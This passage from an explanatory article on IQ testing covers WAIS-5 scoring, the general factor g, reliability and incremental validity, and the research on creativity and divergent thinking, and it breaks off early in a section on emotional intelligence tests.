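# Criticisms of IQ tests as measures of intelligence, and whether they apply to AI evaluation

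## How is an IQ score made?

An IQ score compares a person's performance on a set of mental tasks with that of other people the same age. Psychologists use it to help diagnose intellectual disability and identify gifted pupils, and researchers use it to study how people differ in ability. Critics commonly object that IQ tests leave out abilities such as creativity and emotional sensitivity, that they reward accumulated knowledge over the ability to learn, and that different tests give the same person different scores.

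A researcher who traced Scottish children tested in 1932 makes part of this case in an article in The Conversation. The researcher writes that the tests miss curiosity, intuition and the recognition of other people's feelings, and that performance on them is linked to "content knowledge", which pupils gain by reading and memorising. Similar complaints arise about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems. Whether any of these complaints is fair depends on what the score is, which is easiest to see by building one.

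### From answers to a score

Alfred Binet, a French psychologist, set the pattern for IQ tests in 1905, when Paris needed a way to tell which schoolchildren should go to special classes. His *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) describes a series of short tasks of rising difficulty, at least ten of them in twenty minutes. In the easiest task, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In a slightly harder one, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a cube of wood. Binet kept only tasks that had worked on real children, and he judged each child against normal children of the same age. He warned that the scale does not strictly measure anything, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid end to end like lengths. It produces a ranking, which he thought good enough for practical use.

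That is still true of modern tests. The most widely used test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, named after the American psychologist David Wechsler, whose fifth edition (WAIS-5) came out in 2024. It is a battery, or collection, of 20 types of task called subtests, but only seven count towards the full-scale IQ. Pearson's *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”* (2025), a leaflet from the publisher, gives 45 minutes as the time needed for the IQ. In Vocabulary, the person defines words, and in Similarities, they explain how two things are alike. In Block Design, they copy a pattern with coloured blocks while being timed. Matrix Reasoning is a puzzle about completing a pattern of shapes, and Figure Weights is a puzzle about balancing a scale. In Digit Sequencing, the person hears a string of digits and repeats them in ascending order. In Coding, they copy symbols that stand for numbers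 as fast as possible.

A raw score is the number of points a person earns on a subtest. It means nothing alone, so the publisher first tests a norm sample, a group chosen to resemble the population. The WAIS-5 norm sample was 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, tested between February 2023 and January 2024 (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). The sample was matched to the census on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region, with 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that.

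Pearson's sample *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024) shows how a 70-year-old woman's test is scored. The examiner uses a table for her age band to convert each raw score to a scaled score, on a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3. The last column gives the scaled scores that the same raw scores would earn among people aged 20 to 34.

| Subtest | Raw score | Scaled score, her own age | Scaled score, ages 20–34 |
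|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | 31 | 14 | 13 |
| Vocabulary | 40 | 15 | 16 |
| Block Design | 31 | 11 | 8 |
| Matrix Reasoning | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Figure Weights | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Digit Sequencing | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Coding | 62 | 11 | 9 |
| Sum | | 82 | 71 |

A second table converts the sum of 82 into an IQ of 111. The IQ scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the scores follow the bell curve, so every IQ corresponds to a rank. Someone with an IQ of 111 scored higher than about 77% of people of the same age. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2.3% score above 130, which is two standard deviations above the mean. Because IQs represent ranks, a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, and the scale has no zero point that represents a complete lack of intelligence.

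Her average scaled score is 11.7, a little over half a standard deviation above the mean, but her IQ is nearly three quarters of a standard deviation above the mean. Her IQ is further above the mean because fewer people do fairly well on all seven subtests than on a single subtest, so a set of moderately good scores earns a higher rank than any of those scores would alone.

The last column shows how much the comparison group matters. Seven exactly average subtests would sum to 70, so against people in their twenties and early thirties the same answers would put her close to 100. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, scored the whole adult norm sample on the tables for ages 25 to 34 and found a mean IQ of 97.8 at ages 45 to 54 and 77.8 at ages 85 to 90. Not everything fell at the same rate. In the oldest group the mean for verbal skills was still 91.7, against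 73.2 for processing speed. By the ordinary age norms, of course, the average 87-year-old has an IQ of 100. (The study compared different people of different ages at one time, so some of the gap may come from when they grew up, though adjusting for education changed the IQ figures by only a point or two.)

Norms also become outdated. Americans' performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for most of a century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. People scored against old norms therefore get scores that are too high. The American professional guideline on intellectual disability corrects for this by subtracting 0.3 points for each year since the norms were collected. Courts have often applied this correction in death penalty cases, because the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability in 2002. The rate may now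 be too high. Winter and colleagues calculated a drift of 1.2 points a decade from 186 people who took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, which was normed in 2007–2008. At that rate, the correction for sixteen-year-old norms would be about two points instead of five.

### Why subtests correlate, and what g is

Nothing in the scoring procedure requires the seven subtests to have anything to do with each other. One could add up height, punctuality and skill at darts and put the total on a scale with a mean of 100. What makes an IQ more than that is an empirical finding, first reported by the British psychologist Charles Spearman early in the twentieth century: people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. All the correlations come out positive, though some are weak. (A correlation runs from 0, for no relationship, to 1, where one score fixes the other exactly.)

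Factor analysis is the statistical method for summarising such a pattern. Suppose three subtests correlate .56, .48 and .42 with one another, and a single unobserved factor accounts for all three correlations. Each subtest relates to the factor with some strength, called its loading, and the correlation between two subtests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of .8, .7 and .6 fit perfectly, since .8 × .7 = .56, .8 × .6 = .48 and .7 × .6 = .42. The analyst finds these loadings by working backwards from the correlations. For example, the square of the first loading is .56 × .48 ÷ .42, or .64, so the loading is .8. With a dozen real subtests, no set of loadings reproduces every correlation exactly, so a computer finds the set that comes closest. The factor is called g, the general factor.

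Squaring a subtest's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that g accounts for. For the German edition of Wechsler's scale for children, *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the German WISC-V for Clinical Interpretability* reports loadings of .74 for Similarities and .50 for Symbol Search, a speeded task of spotting symbols. So g accounts for a little over half of the differences between children on Similarities, but only a quarter of those on Symbol Search. Loadings show which subtests are good indicators of g, and speeded clerical tasks usually are not.

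How much of the variance (the statistical measure of how much people differ) g explains across a whole battery is less settled than textbooks suggest. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the usual figure of 40 to 60%. Stankov (2020), in *Turtles All the Way Down*, objected that the figure depends on which tests are included. The psychologist John Carroll, in a huge survey of the field published in 1993, found an average correlation between tests of .29. If a dozen tests all correlate at .29, the strongest single summary of them captures .29 + .71/12, or about 35% of the variance, which is Stankov's figure. Adding tasks of touch, movement and speed lowers the share to around 25%. A battery of similar paper-and-pencil tasks will therefore make g look stronger than a more varied battery would, which matters for the objections about omitted abilities.

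Researchers disagree about why the correlations exist. Spearman's successors have mostly read g as a cause, some general property of the mind or brain that helps with every task. The sampling account, which dates to 1916 and which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* calls "not easily dismissed", holds that any two tests draw on some of the same elementary processes. This overlap alone would produce the positive correlations, without any general ability. On a third view, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow: a larger vocabulary makes reasoning problems easier to learn from, and better reasoning helps in picking up words. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabulary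 gained more in reasoning, and people with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a model with g behind both. This is good evidence that abilities can help one another grow, but the study covers only two abilities over a short period of late development, and it leaves open why they correlated in the first place.

McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes two things that are often both called g. Psychometric g is the factor the calculation produces. Theoretical g is the biological mechanism that might produce that factor, and nobody has identified one. Psychometric g exists wherever the correlations do, under all three explanations. Criticism of theoretical g does not affect how useful an IQ score is for prediction, and for the same reason a good record of prediction cannot establish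 that theoretical g exists.

### Abilities between the subtest and g

In real batteries, some pairs of subtests correlate more strongly than their loadings on g imply. For example, two vocabulary tasks correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a puzzle about rotating blocks. These leftover clusters led to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and Carroll, which is now the standard classification of human abilities. The bottom of its three levels contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as knowledge of word meanings or short-term storage of sounds. These group into broad abilities, and g is at the top.

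Papers differ on how many broad abilities there are. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight: comprehension–knowledge (also called crystallised ability), fluid reasoning, working memory, learning efficiency, retrieval fluency, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales* allows up to 17. The argument about knowledge and learning depends on two of these abilities. Fluid reasoning is the handling of new problems where learned knowledge helps little, and crystallised ability is the knowledge and verbal skill a person has acquired.

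The WAIS-5 reports separate index scores for five of the eight abilities: verbal comprehension, visual-spatial processing, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. It has no index for auditory processing, learning efficiency or retrieval fluency, so the leading IQ test mostly leaves out three abilities that psychologists themselves recognise. The usual defence is that the score still gives information about them through g. In McGrew's analysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19, learning efficiency loaded .83 on g, the same as fluid reasoning, while crystallised ability loaded .89. A loading of .83 leaves about 30% of the differences in that ability outside g, so even a perfect measure of g would miss roughly that much.

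Two of the theorists the model is named after disagreed about g. Horn rejected it as a statistical abstraction, while Carroll defended it but wrote that it might turn out to be "merely a mathematical artifact". The joint label dates from 1999, when a test author, Richard Woodcock, needed a common name for the theories behind two batteries then in development. McGrew, who worked on one of those batteries, now thinks the plural "theories" would be more honest. Critics have also complained of circularity, because the designers of the Woodcock–Johnson tests built them to fit the theory and then offered the results as support for it. McGrew answers that the same structure has since appeared in other data, including a joint analysis of six batteries in which 65 of 66 tests behaved as the theory predicts.

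### The score, the factor and intelligence

An IQ score, the factor g and intelligence in the everyday sense are different things. An IQ score describes one person's performance, such as the 70-year-old woman's 111 on seven subtests, taken on one day and compared with one norm sample. The factor g is calculated from how scores vary together across many people, so testing one person can't produce it, although a person's IQ estimates where they stand on it. Intelligence in the everyday sense is a looser idea than either, and psychologists have never agreed on a definition.

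Binet thought the core of intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense". He considered memory separate from intelligence, and described a girl who had a far better memory than he did but was plainly lacking in intelligence. He also wanted to measure natural intelligence apart from schooling, so he gave children nothing to read or write. Wechsler, whose name is on the tests, defined intelligence more broadly. *David Wechsler, PhD*, a short biography from Pearson, quotes him describing it as a "global capacity" to act with purpose, think rationally and deal effectively with one's surroundings, and adds that he counted personality among the things that shape it.

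*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) gives the definition most often cited in defence of the tests. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, including from experience. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted the statement for the *Wall Street Journal* during the public quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ and social class. It had substantial support among the academics she invited to sign, though she compiled the list herself. Of the 131 invited, 52 signed and 48 replied and declined, including seven who said that it did not represent the mainstream.

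The statement is relevant to all three objections. It acknowledges that the tests "do not measure creativity, character, personality" and are not intended to. It counts quick learning as part of intelligence, which raises the question of whether a vocabulary score shows how quickly someone learns. It also says that all intelligence tests, verbal or not, "measure the same intelligence", which is a much stronger claim than that their scores correlate.

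The dispute over IQ is mostly about how well performance on tests reflects mental ability in real life. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence (2007)* includes an entry that gives these two things separate names, and a third name to the biological basis of mental ability. The collection also includes the old formula "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Under that definition, no test could leave anything out, but the word "intelligence" would tell us little, since even a test of darts would measure it if somebody called it an intelligence test.

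### Reliability, validity and what a new test adds

Reliability is the degree to which a score would repeat if the person were tested again. The WAIS-5 full-scale IQ has a reliability of .97, estimated from a single sitting. When 201 people were retested after about a month, their two scores correlated at .93. The typical error in one person's score is 15 × √(1 − .97), or 2.6 points, which is why the 70-year-old woman's report gives a range of 106 to 116 around her score of 111. Single subtests are much less reliable. The error printed for her Coding score implies a reliability of about .81. Adding subtests together partly cancels chance errors, which is a good reason to use a battery even without an interest in g.

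A score can be repeatable without measuring intelligence, as a tape measure's readings of head size are. Construct validity is the evidence that a score reflects the attribute it is said to measure. For the WAIS-5, Winter and colleagues' study of ageing notes that the subtests correlate, the factors match the broad abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, scores change with age as theory predicts, and groups such as gifted people or people with brain injuries score as expected. The new IQ also correlates .92 with the old edition's. This evidence shows that the parts of the battery are related to one another and that it measures what earlier IQ tests measured. It is weaker evidence that those earlier tests measured intelligence in Wechsler's sense, because most of the comparisons are among IQ tests and their subtests.

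Prediction of outcomes outside the family carries more weight, and here critics who say that IQ tests omit something important can make a claim that is open to checking. If the omitted ability matters, a test of it should improve predictions that already use IQ. The improvement is called incremental validity. Let r₁ be the correlation of IQ with some outcome, such as job performance, r₂ the correlation of the new test with that outcome, and r₁₂ the correlation between IQ and the new test. The best weighted combination of the two then correlates R with the outcome, where

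R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

If IQ correlates .5 with the outcome (r₁), the new test correlates .3 with it (r₂), and the two tests correlate .25 with each other (r₁₂), the numerator is .25 + .09 − .075 = .265 and the denominator is 1 − .0625 = .9375. R² is then .283, so adding the new test raises R from .50 to about .53. If the two tests instead correlate .60 with each other, the numerator is .25 + .09 − .18 = .16, the denominator is .64, and R² is exactly .25, so R stays at .50. The new test still correlates .3 with the outcome, but its overlap with IQ accounts for all of that correlation (.5 × .6 = .3). A new test improves the prediction only when r₂ differs from r₁ × r₁₂, so a sizable r₂ alone doesn't show that the test adds anything.

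In this example, even a test unrelated to IQ would raise R only to .58, so one should expect small gains from a real ability that IQ tests omit. The gain also depends on the outcome being predicted. A creativity test might add nothing when predicting exam marks but a good deal when predicting patents.

A gain can also be spurious if the study measured IQ badly, as many do by using a ten-minute screening test instead of a full battery. Suppose some trait correlates .6 with the outcome, and a short IQ test measures that trait with a reliability of .70. The test's correlation with the outcome is .6 × √.70, or .50. Adding a second test of the same trait, with a reliability of .50, raises R to .53, just as the new ability did above, but only because the trait has been measured twice. With a full battery that has a reliability of .97, R starts at .59 and stays there when the second test is added.

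## Do IQ tests leave out creativity?

An item on an IQ test usually has one right answer. Only one shape completes a Matrix Reasoning pattern, and only one choice balances the scale in Figure Weights. Vocabulary and Similarities let people answer in their own words, but examiners still score each answer by how close it comes to a correct one. Creative work does not fit this format, because psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and useful, and many different ideas can be both. Bates (2026) adds in *Creative Achievement* that repeating an existing solution does not count as creative, whereas the answer to an IQ item is already known before anyone takes the test.

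The critics are therefore right that IQ tests leave out creativity, and the statement Gottfredson drafted in defence of the tests concedes this. The remaining dispute is whether creativity is part of intelligence, which would make a test without it a bad measure of intelligence, or a separate attribute, like patience, that nobody should expect an IQ to reflect.

### Scoring a list of uses for a tin can

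Most of the evidence comes from tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied or original answers to an open question. The most common is the alternate-uses task. The examiner names an everyday object, such as a can (the example in *Gray matter correlates of creative potential*), and asks for as many uncommon and creative uses as the person can think of, often within a few minutes. Suppose someone gives the six answers below, and the researchers already have answers from several hundred other people.

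| Answer | Share of people who gave it | Category | Point for rarity | Rater's mark (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pencils in it | 62% | container | 0 | 1 |
| Grow herbs in it | 34% | container | 0 | 2 |
| Carry water in it | 21% | container | 0 | 1 |
| Beat it like a drum | 15% | instrument | 0 | 2 |
| Punch holes in it to make a lantern | 3% | lighting | 1 | 4 |
| Roll it down a hill | 1% | toy | 1 | 1 |

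Fluency is the number of usable answers, here 6. Flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, here 4. Some researchers score originality by giving a point for each answer that few other people thought of, for a total of 2 here with a 5% cut-off. Others ask human raters to score each idea for novelty or cleverness, and the average here is 1.8.

The two originality scores differ for rolling the can down a hill, an idea that is rare but not clever. Rarity scores also rise with the number of ideas. If one idea in twenty is rare, a person who lists twenty ideas can expect one point and a person who lists five can expect a quarter of a point, although their ideas are equally good. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, Gerwig and colleagues (2021) discarded 444 of the 1,293 correlations they had collected because of this problem. Human ratings avoid it but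 have other problems. Raters in different studies look for different things, and averaging the ratings lowers people's scores when they write down their ordinary ideas. The person above would have averaged 4 by listing only the lantern. A time limit favours fast typists. Even supporters of these tests accept that the tests capture only one aspect of creativity.

The main alternative to divergent thinking tests is to have people make something, such as a poem or a collage, and ask experts in the field to rate it. The experts' ratings agree surprisingly well. *Relationships among creativity indices* describes the method as valid and objective but time-consuming, and most large studies have used divergent thinking tests instead.

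### Where divergent thinking belongs, and why publishers omit it

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford began modern research on creativity with his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, he said that creativity extends "well beyond the domain of intelligence" and that intelligence tests could not measure it. He later included "divergent production" as one of the mental operations in his model of human abilities, the Structure of Intellect, so his work supports both sides of the argument.

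The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model also includes divergent thinking in intelligence. It classes divergent thinking under long-term storage and retrieval, the ability to put information into memory and get it out again, rather than under fluid reasoning, which deals with new problems. Kaufman (2015), in *Why Creativity Isn't in IQ Tests, Why it Matters*, explains that this is because someone thinking of uses for a can is searching memory for things a can resembles. The narrow abilities under long-term storage and retrieval include several kinds of fluency, flexibility with figures, and originality. The eight-ability version of the model splits this broad ability into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency, two of the abilities for which the WAIS-5 has no index.

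Kaufman found only four subtests that measure fluency in a way relevant to creativity, and none of them are in a Wechsler IQ battery. Kaufman found no subtests that scored flexibility or originality.

Kaufman, whose parents wrote well-known IQ tests, gives three reasons why the tests leave out creativity. Divergent-thinking tests date from the 1950s and cover only one aspect of creativity, so adding one would hardly modernise an IQ test. Expert ratings are too slow and expensive for a test that publishers sell in large numbers. Publishers are also businesses that avoid risk, which he regards as the real obstacle. He thinks the technical problems can be solved. A publisher already tests thousands of people to set the norms and could record how common each answer was, as researchers once did for a verbal fluency subtest in a children's battery. Computers could also learn to imitate expert raters.

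Kaufman's case against the publishers would be stronger with evidence from inside the companies, but unreliability is a weak reason to leave out creativity tests. Gerwig and colleagues put the average reliability of divergent-thinking tests at .78, close to that of the Coding subtest in the WAIS-5. Kaufman wants creativity tests included for completeness, but also because they tend to show no differences between ethnic groups, so he expects them to narrow the gaps in IQ. In the meantime, the Scientific American article *Finding Creativity on IQ Tests* recommends that examiners pick subtests from several batteries and look for signs of creative potential in the answers.

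### How strongly IQ and divergent thinking correlate

In 2005 the psychologist K. H. Kim pooled 21 studies of 45,880 people and found a correlation of .17 between IQ and divergent thinking. This means that about 3% of the variation in one (.17 squared) is associated with variation in the other. Gerwig and colleagues later pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found a correlation of .25.

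The rise comes mainly from a correction for measurement error, not from a stronger link in newer studies. Chance error in either test pulls an observed correlation towards zero, so Gerwig and colleagues divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. With typical reliabilities of .78 and .79, the divisor is .785. Studies from Kim's period averaged .19 before correction, close to Kim's own figure, and .26 after it. Later studies gave almost the same results.

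The correlation between creativity and intelligence depends more on how researchers run the creativity test than on when they run it. Scores for fluency, the number of ideas a person produces, correlated .20 with intelligence. Under ordinary test conditions, the correlation was .31 to .37 when examiners told people to be creative and scored originality, though the top of that range comes from composite scores and partly reflects other differences between the studies. Only 14 studies told people to be creative, while 59 just asked for many ideas. In studies that presented the task as a game with no time limit, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps a relaxed setting removes exam nerves, or perhaps people don't try very hard at a game. If nerves are the explanation, some of the correlation in the other studies reflects skill at taking tests.

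The link between intelligence and divergent thinking did not depend on whether the intelligence test measured g, fluid reasoning or crystallised ability. This is some evidence against both the view that divergent thinking is mainly reasoning and the view that it is mainly knowledge.

A second group of studies reports much higher correlations between creativity and g. A score on the tin-can task reflects creativity, luck and how much the person knows about tin cans. If the same people also list uses for a brick and a newspaper, factor analysis can separate what the three scores have in common from what is specific to each, just as it extracts g from a set of subtests. Researchers then correlate this common part, called a latent variable, with g. A well-known 1965 study of 151 children found a correlation of .09, and a 2008 reanalysis using this method raised it to .22. Weiss, Steger and colleagues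 (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, list recent estimates between .40 and .51, and Gerwig and colleagues cite one of .63.

Removing measurement error accounts for part of the increase. Weiss and colleagues also cite the breadth of the tests, because low correlations often come from narrow measures or from pooling very different ones. In recent studies of this kind, researchers have often asked for creative answers and also rated their quality, both of which favour a high correlation. The latent correlations better show how the underlying abilities are related, but schools and employers have only test scores, for which the correlation is still about .2.

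Two other meta-analyses found similar results. Serban, Kepes and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and creativity*, pooled 135 samples with 65,829 adults in total and found a correlation of .27 before correction and .33 after. They counted a wider range of abilities as creativity, including some problem-solving skills close to those in an IQ test, which probably raised the average. Broad retrieval ability was one of the two broad abilities most closely related to creativity, as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model would predict. Abdulla Alabbasi, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Divergent Thinking in Gifted and Nongifted Students*, found across 54 studies that gifted pupils scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than others on divergent thinking, although some definitions of giftedness already include creativity.

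### Does IQ stop mattering at 120?

IQ and creativity could be weakly correlated over the whole range of scores but strongly correlated in part of it. According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity rises with IQ up to a score of about 120 and is unrelated to it above that. If so, people with an IQ of 140 would be no more creative, on average, than people with an IQ of 120.

Weiss and colleagues trace the threshold hypothesis to a misreading of Guilford. He wrote that a high IQ was "almost a necessary condition" for strong divergent production but not a sufficient one. His claim implies that a graph of divergent thinking against IQ will be triangular, because people with low IQs all score low while people with high IQs score anywhere from low to high. The average score can still rise in a straight line across the whole IQ range, whereas the threshold hypothesis requires it to level off.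 Guilford and a colleague looked for this leveling off in 1973 and did not find it, although 20 of their 25 graphs for one group of tasks were triangular.

The oldest test of the threshold hypothesis splits a sample at an IQ of 120 and compares the correlations between IQ and creativity on either side. This method tends to produce a threshold where none exists, because IQs vary less above 120 than below it, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. If IQ and creativity correlate .25 in the population and the relation is perfectly linear, the correlation will be about .21 among people below 120 and .10 among people above it. The choice of 120 also has no firm basis in theory, so a researcher can try other cut-offs until one appears to show a threshold.

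Weiss and colleagues therefore kept IQ as a continuous scale. In samples of 456 and 438 people, they examined the scatter of scores, searched for an IQ at which two joined straight lines would fit better than one, and repeatedly fitted a model of creativity along the IQ range, each time giving most weight to the people nearest a given IQ. They found no threshold in either sample with any of these methods, and they recommend abandoning the hypothesis. If their samples followed the usual bell curve, each contained only about 40 people above 120, too few to rule out a slight bend.

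*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (2026), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, found a correlation of .12 between scores on a matrix test and an alternate-uses task among 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in an enrichment programme. The slope did not change significantly at an IQ of 120, and a line with a bend there fitted worse than a straight one after allowing for its extra complexity. The best-fitting single bend was at an IQ of 102. Below that point, a ten-point increase in IQ was associated with about one more idea on the alternate-uses task, compared with about 0.3 more above it.

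The Hong Kong researchers believe the bend at an IQ of 102 is real. A significance test and several kinds of fitted curve support some flattening, but on the measure they used to choose between models, the bent line did only about two points better than the straight one, and they treat a difference of six to ten as strong evidence. The average IQ in the programme was nearly 120, so only about one student in ten can have scored below 102. The bend was at 110 for the youngest children and 95 for the oldest teenagers. The study also counted ideas without judging their quality. At most, it shows that IQ matters somewhat less for fluency above the average, which is a much weaker claim than a ceiling at 120.

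Earlier studies had put the threshold at an IQ of 85 in Germany, 109 in China, 100 in the United Arab Emirates and 128 in Russia. The margin of error for the Emirati estimate ran from 76 to 124. Some of this variation might be cultural, but we would also expect it if researchers were mistaking noise for a threshold. *Emotional Intelligence May Be Associated with Some Forms of Creative Potential* still describes the threshold hypothesis as supported by meta-analyses, but the best-known one, Kim's, found correlations between IQ and creativity of .24 below 120 and .20 above it, which did not differ significantly.

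### From listing ideas to creative work

Divergent thinking matters mostly because it might lead to inventions, books or music. Researchers measure these achievements directly with questionnaires such as the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, which covers ten fields from dance to scientific discovery. In each field, people choose from statements ranging from having no training to having won recognition for their work. Most people score near the bottom.

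Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, pooled 117 correlations from 30 studies and found that intelligence and creative achievement correlated .16 on average. Intelligence was more closely related to achievement in science than in the arts. In one long-term study they describe, childhood scores on a matrix test correlated only .05 with creative achievement at age 52. They didn't expect a large figure, because a creative career develops over decades rather than the minutes an IQ test takes, and because many bright people never choose such a career.

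Bates studied the same relationship in 1,622 Australian twins who completed both ability tests and an achievement questionnaire, which he extended to cover business, politics and the military. IQ correlated .22 with achievement in those enterprising fields, .16 with achievement in science and .00 with achievement in the arts. The ability tests had only 18 questions in all, so the true correlations for science and enterprise are probably somewhat higher.

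By comparing identical with non-identical twins, Bates then estimated how far the same genes lie behind ability and achievement. He reports a genetic correlation of exactly zero between g and a general creativity factor. That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because his model already lets g act directly on each kind of achievement and leaves the creativity factor to account for the rest. The direct paths from g are more informative: .29 for science and for enterprise, and close to zero for the arts. (The abstract also gives the heritability of creative achievement, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, as .56. In the results .56 is a path coefficient, which has to be squared to give a heritability of about .31. Identical twins correlated only .37, which leaves no room for .56.)

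### A missing part or a different attribute?

One way to judge whether leaving out creativity matters is to measure incremental validity, the improvement a new test brings to a prediction that already uses IQ. Bates quotes a meta-analysis by Kim in which creative achievement correlated .17 with IQ and .22 with divergent thinking. If IQ and divergent thinking correlate .17 with each other, as in Kim's 2005 figures, the best combination of the two correlates .26 with achievement. Adding divergent thinking to IQ then raises the share of the differences in achievement accounted for from about 3% to nearly 7%. Both shares are small, and the result is only a rough guide because the three correlations come from different sets of studies.

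The gain cannot come merely from measuring the same trait twice, since two tests of one trait would correlate far more than .17. Direct evidence also comes from the long-term data of the American psychologist E. Paul Torrance, who tested schoolchildren's creativity. *The Road to Creative Achievement* reports that a reanalysis of these data found that creative potential was the strongest predictor of real-life achievement up to 20 years later, and that intelligence improved the prediction further.

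A gain in prediction alone does not show that creativity is part of intelligence, because a personality trait such as openness to experience could produce one too. The correlation with g is a better test. After correction for measurement error, divergent thinking correlates with g at an estimated .40 to .63. A separate attribute should correlate near zero, while learning efficiency and fluid reasoning each loaded .83 on g in McGrew's analysis. Divergent thinking therefore belongs in a model of mental abilities, as one of the less typical abilities, and a battery that claims to follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model is incomplete without it. Creative achievement, by contrast, correlates about .16 with intelligence, and in the arts it may be unrelated to IQ. It also depends on motivation, training and opportunity, so counting it as part of intelligence would stretch the term to cover most of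 what shapes a career.

Adding a divergent-thinking subtest to an IQ test would do little to make IQ reflect creativity. Suppose the seven WAIS-5 subtests correlate .45 with one another, and an eighth, for divergent thinking, correlates .17 with their total. The eight-subtest total would correlate .98 with the old one, so hardly anyone's IQ would change much. Its correlation with creative achievement would rise only from .17 to .20, whereas keeping IQ and divergent thinking as separate scores and using both as predictors would give .26.

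A separate creativity score matters most when a school or an employer chooses people for creative work. If IQ and divergent thinking correlate .25, a programme that admits the top tenth of pupils by IQ will miss about four fifths of the top tenth in divergent thinking. At a correlation of .50, it will still miss about two thirds.

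## Do IQ tests leave out emotional sensitivity?

None of the seven subtests used to calculate a WAIS-5 IQ measures how well a person reads faces or predicts how a friend will take bad news. The article in The Conversation lists recognising other people's feelings among the things IQ tests miss, which is correct as a description of the subtests. The omission matters if recognising feelings is a mental ability and IQ scores do not already reflect most of it. Psychologists have studied both questions under the name emotional intelligence, a term they use for three different things.

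### Self-ratings, mixed models and tasks

The easiest way to measure emotional intelligence is to ask people to rate themselves. A typical questionnaire item, quoted in Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence*, is "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others", and people mark how much they agree. Mixed models also include traits such as optimism, motivation and confidence in one's own abilities. The psychologist Daniel Goleman popularized this broad version in 1995, claiming that it matters more for success than IQ. Joseph and Newman (2015), in *Emotional Intelligence*, call it a "grab bag of everything that is not cognitive ability". The remaining approach, ability emotional intelligence, treats emotional intelligence as a skill and tests it with tasks that have better and worse answers.

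Self-ratings of emotional intelligence and tasks that test it do not measure the same thing. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) gave both to 3,000 adults, and the two scores correlated −.07. Joseph and Newman report that women score about half a standard deviation higher than men on the tasks, but the sexes rate themselves almost identically on questionnaires. In *Emotional intelligence and socioemotional attributes*, Mayer and Caruso (2025) want to stop using the name "emotional intelligence" for the questionnaires. Only the tasks are relevant to the objection to IQ tests, because people's opinions of their own skill don't measure that skill, just as self-estimated IQ doesn't measure intelligence.

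### What the tasks ask

Psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey introduced the theory of emotional intelligence in 1990. With David Caruso, they later wrote its best-known ability test, the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). The second edition came out in 2025 and has 83 scored questions in four areas. For perceiving emotions, test-takers name the emotion shown in short videos of faces and outline sketches of posture. For connecting emotions, they match a feeling to its level of energy and pleasantness or to bodily sensations. For understanding emotions, they predict how someone's mood will change after an event or identify which simple emotions combine into a complex one. For managing emotions, they read about people interacting and pick the response most likely to produce a stated emotional result. The publisher scales the total score like an IQ.

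### Who decides the right answer?

A Matrix Reasoning puzzle has a pattern that determines the right answer, but a question about a friend's mood does not, and the MSCEIT's designers have changed their scoring method twice. They first argued for general consensus scoring, which gives an answer credit according to how many people choose it. If 60% of the public think the man in a photograph is happy and 30% think he is embarrassed, "happy" earns .60 and "embarrassed" earns .30, even if he was embarrassed. People who read faces better than most therefore lose marks on the items where they are right and most people are wrong.

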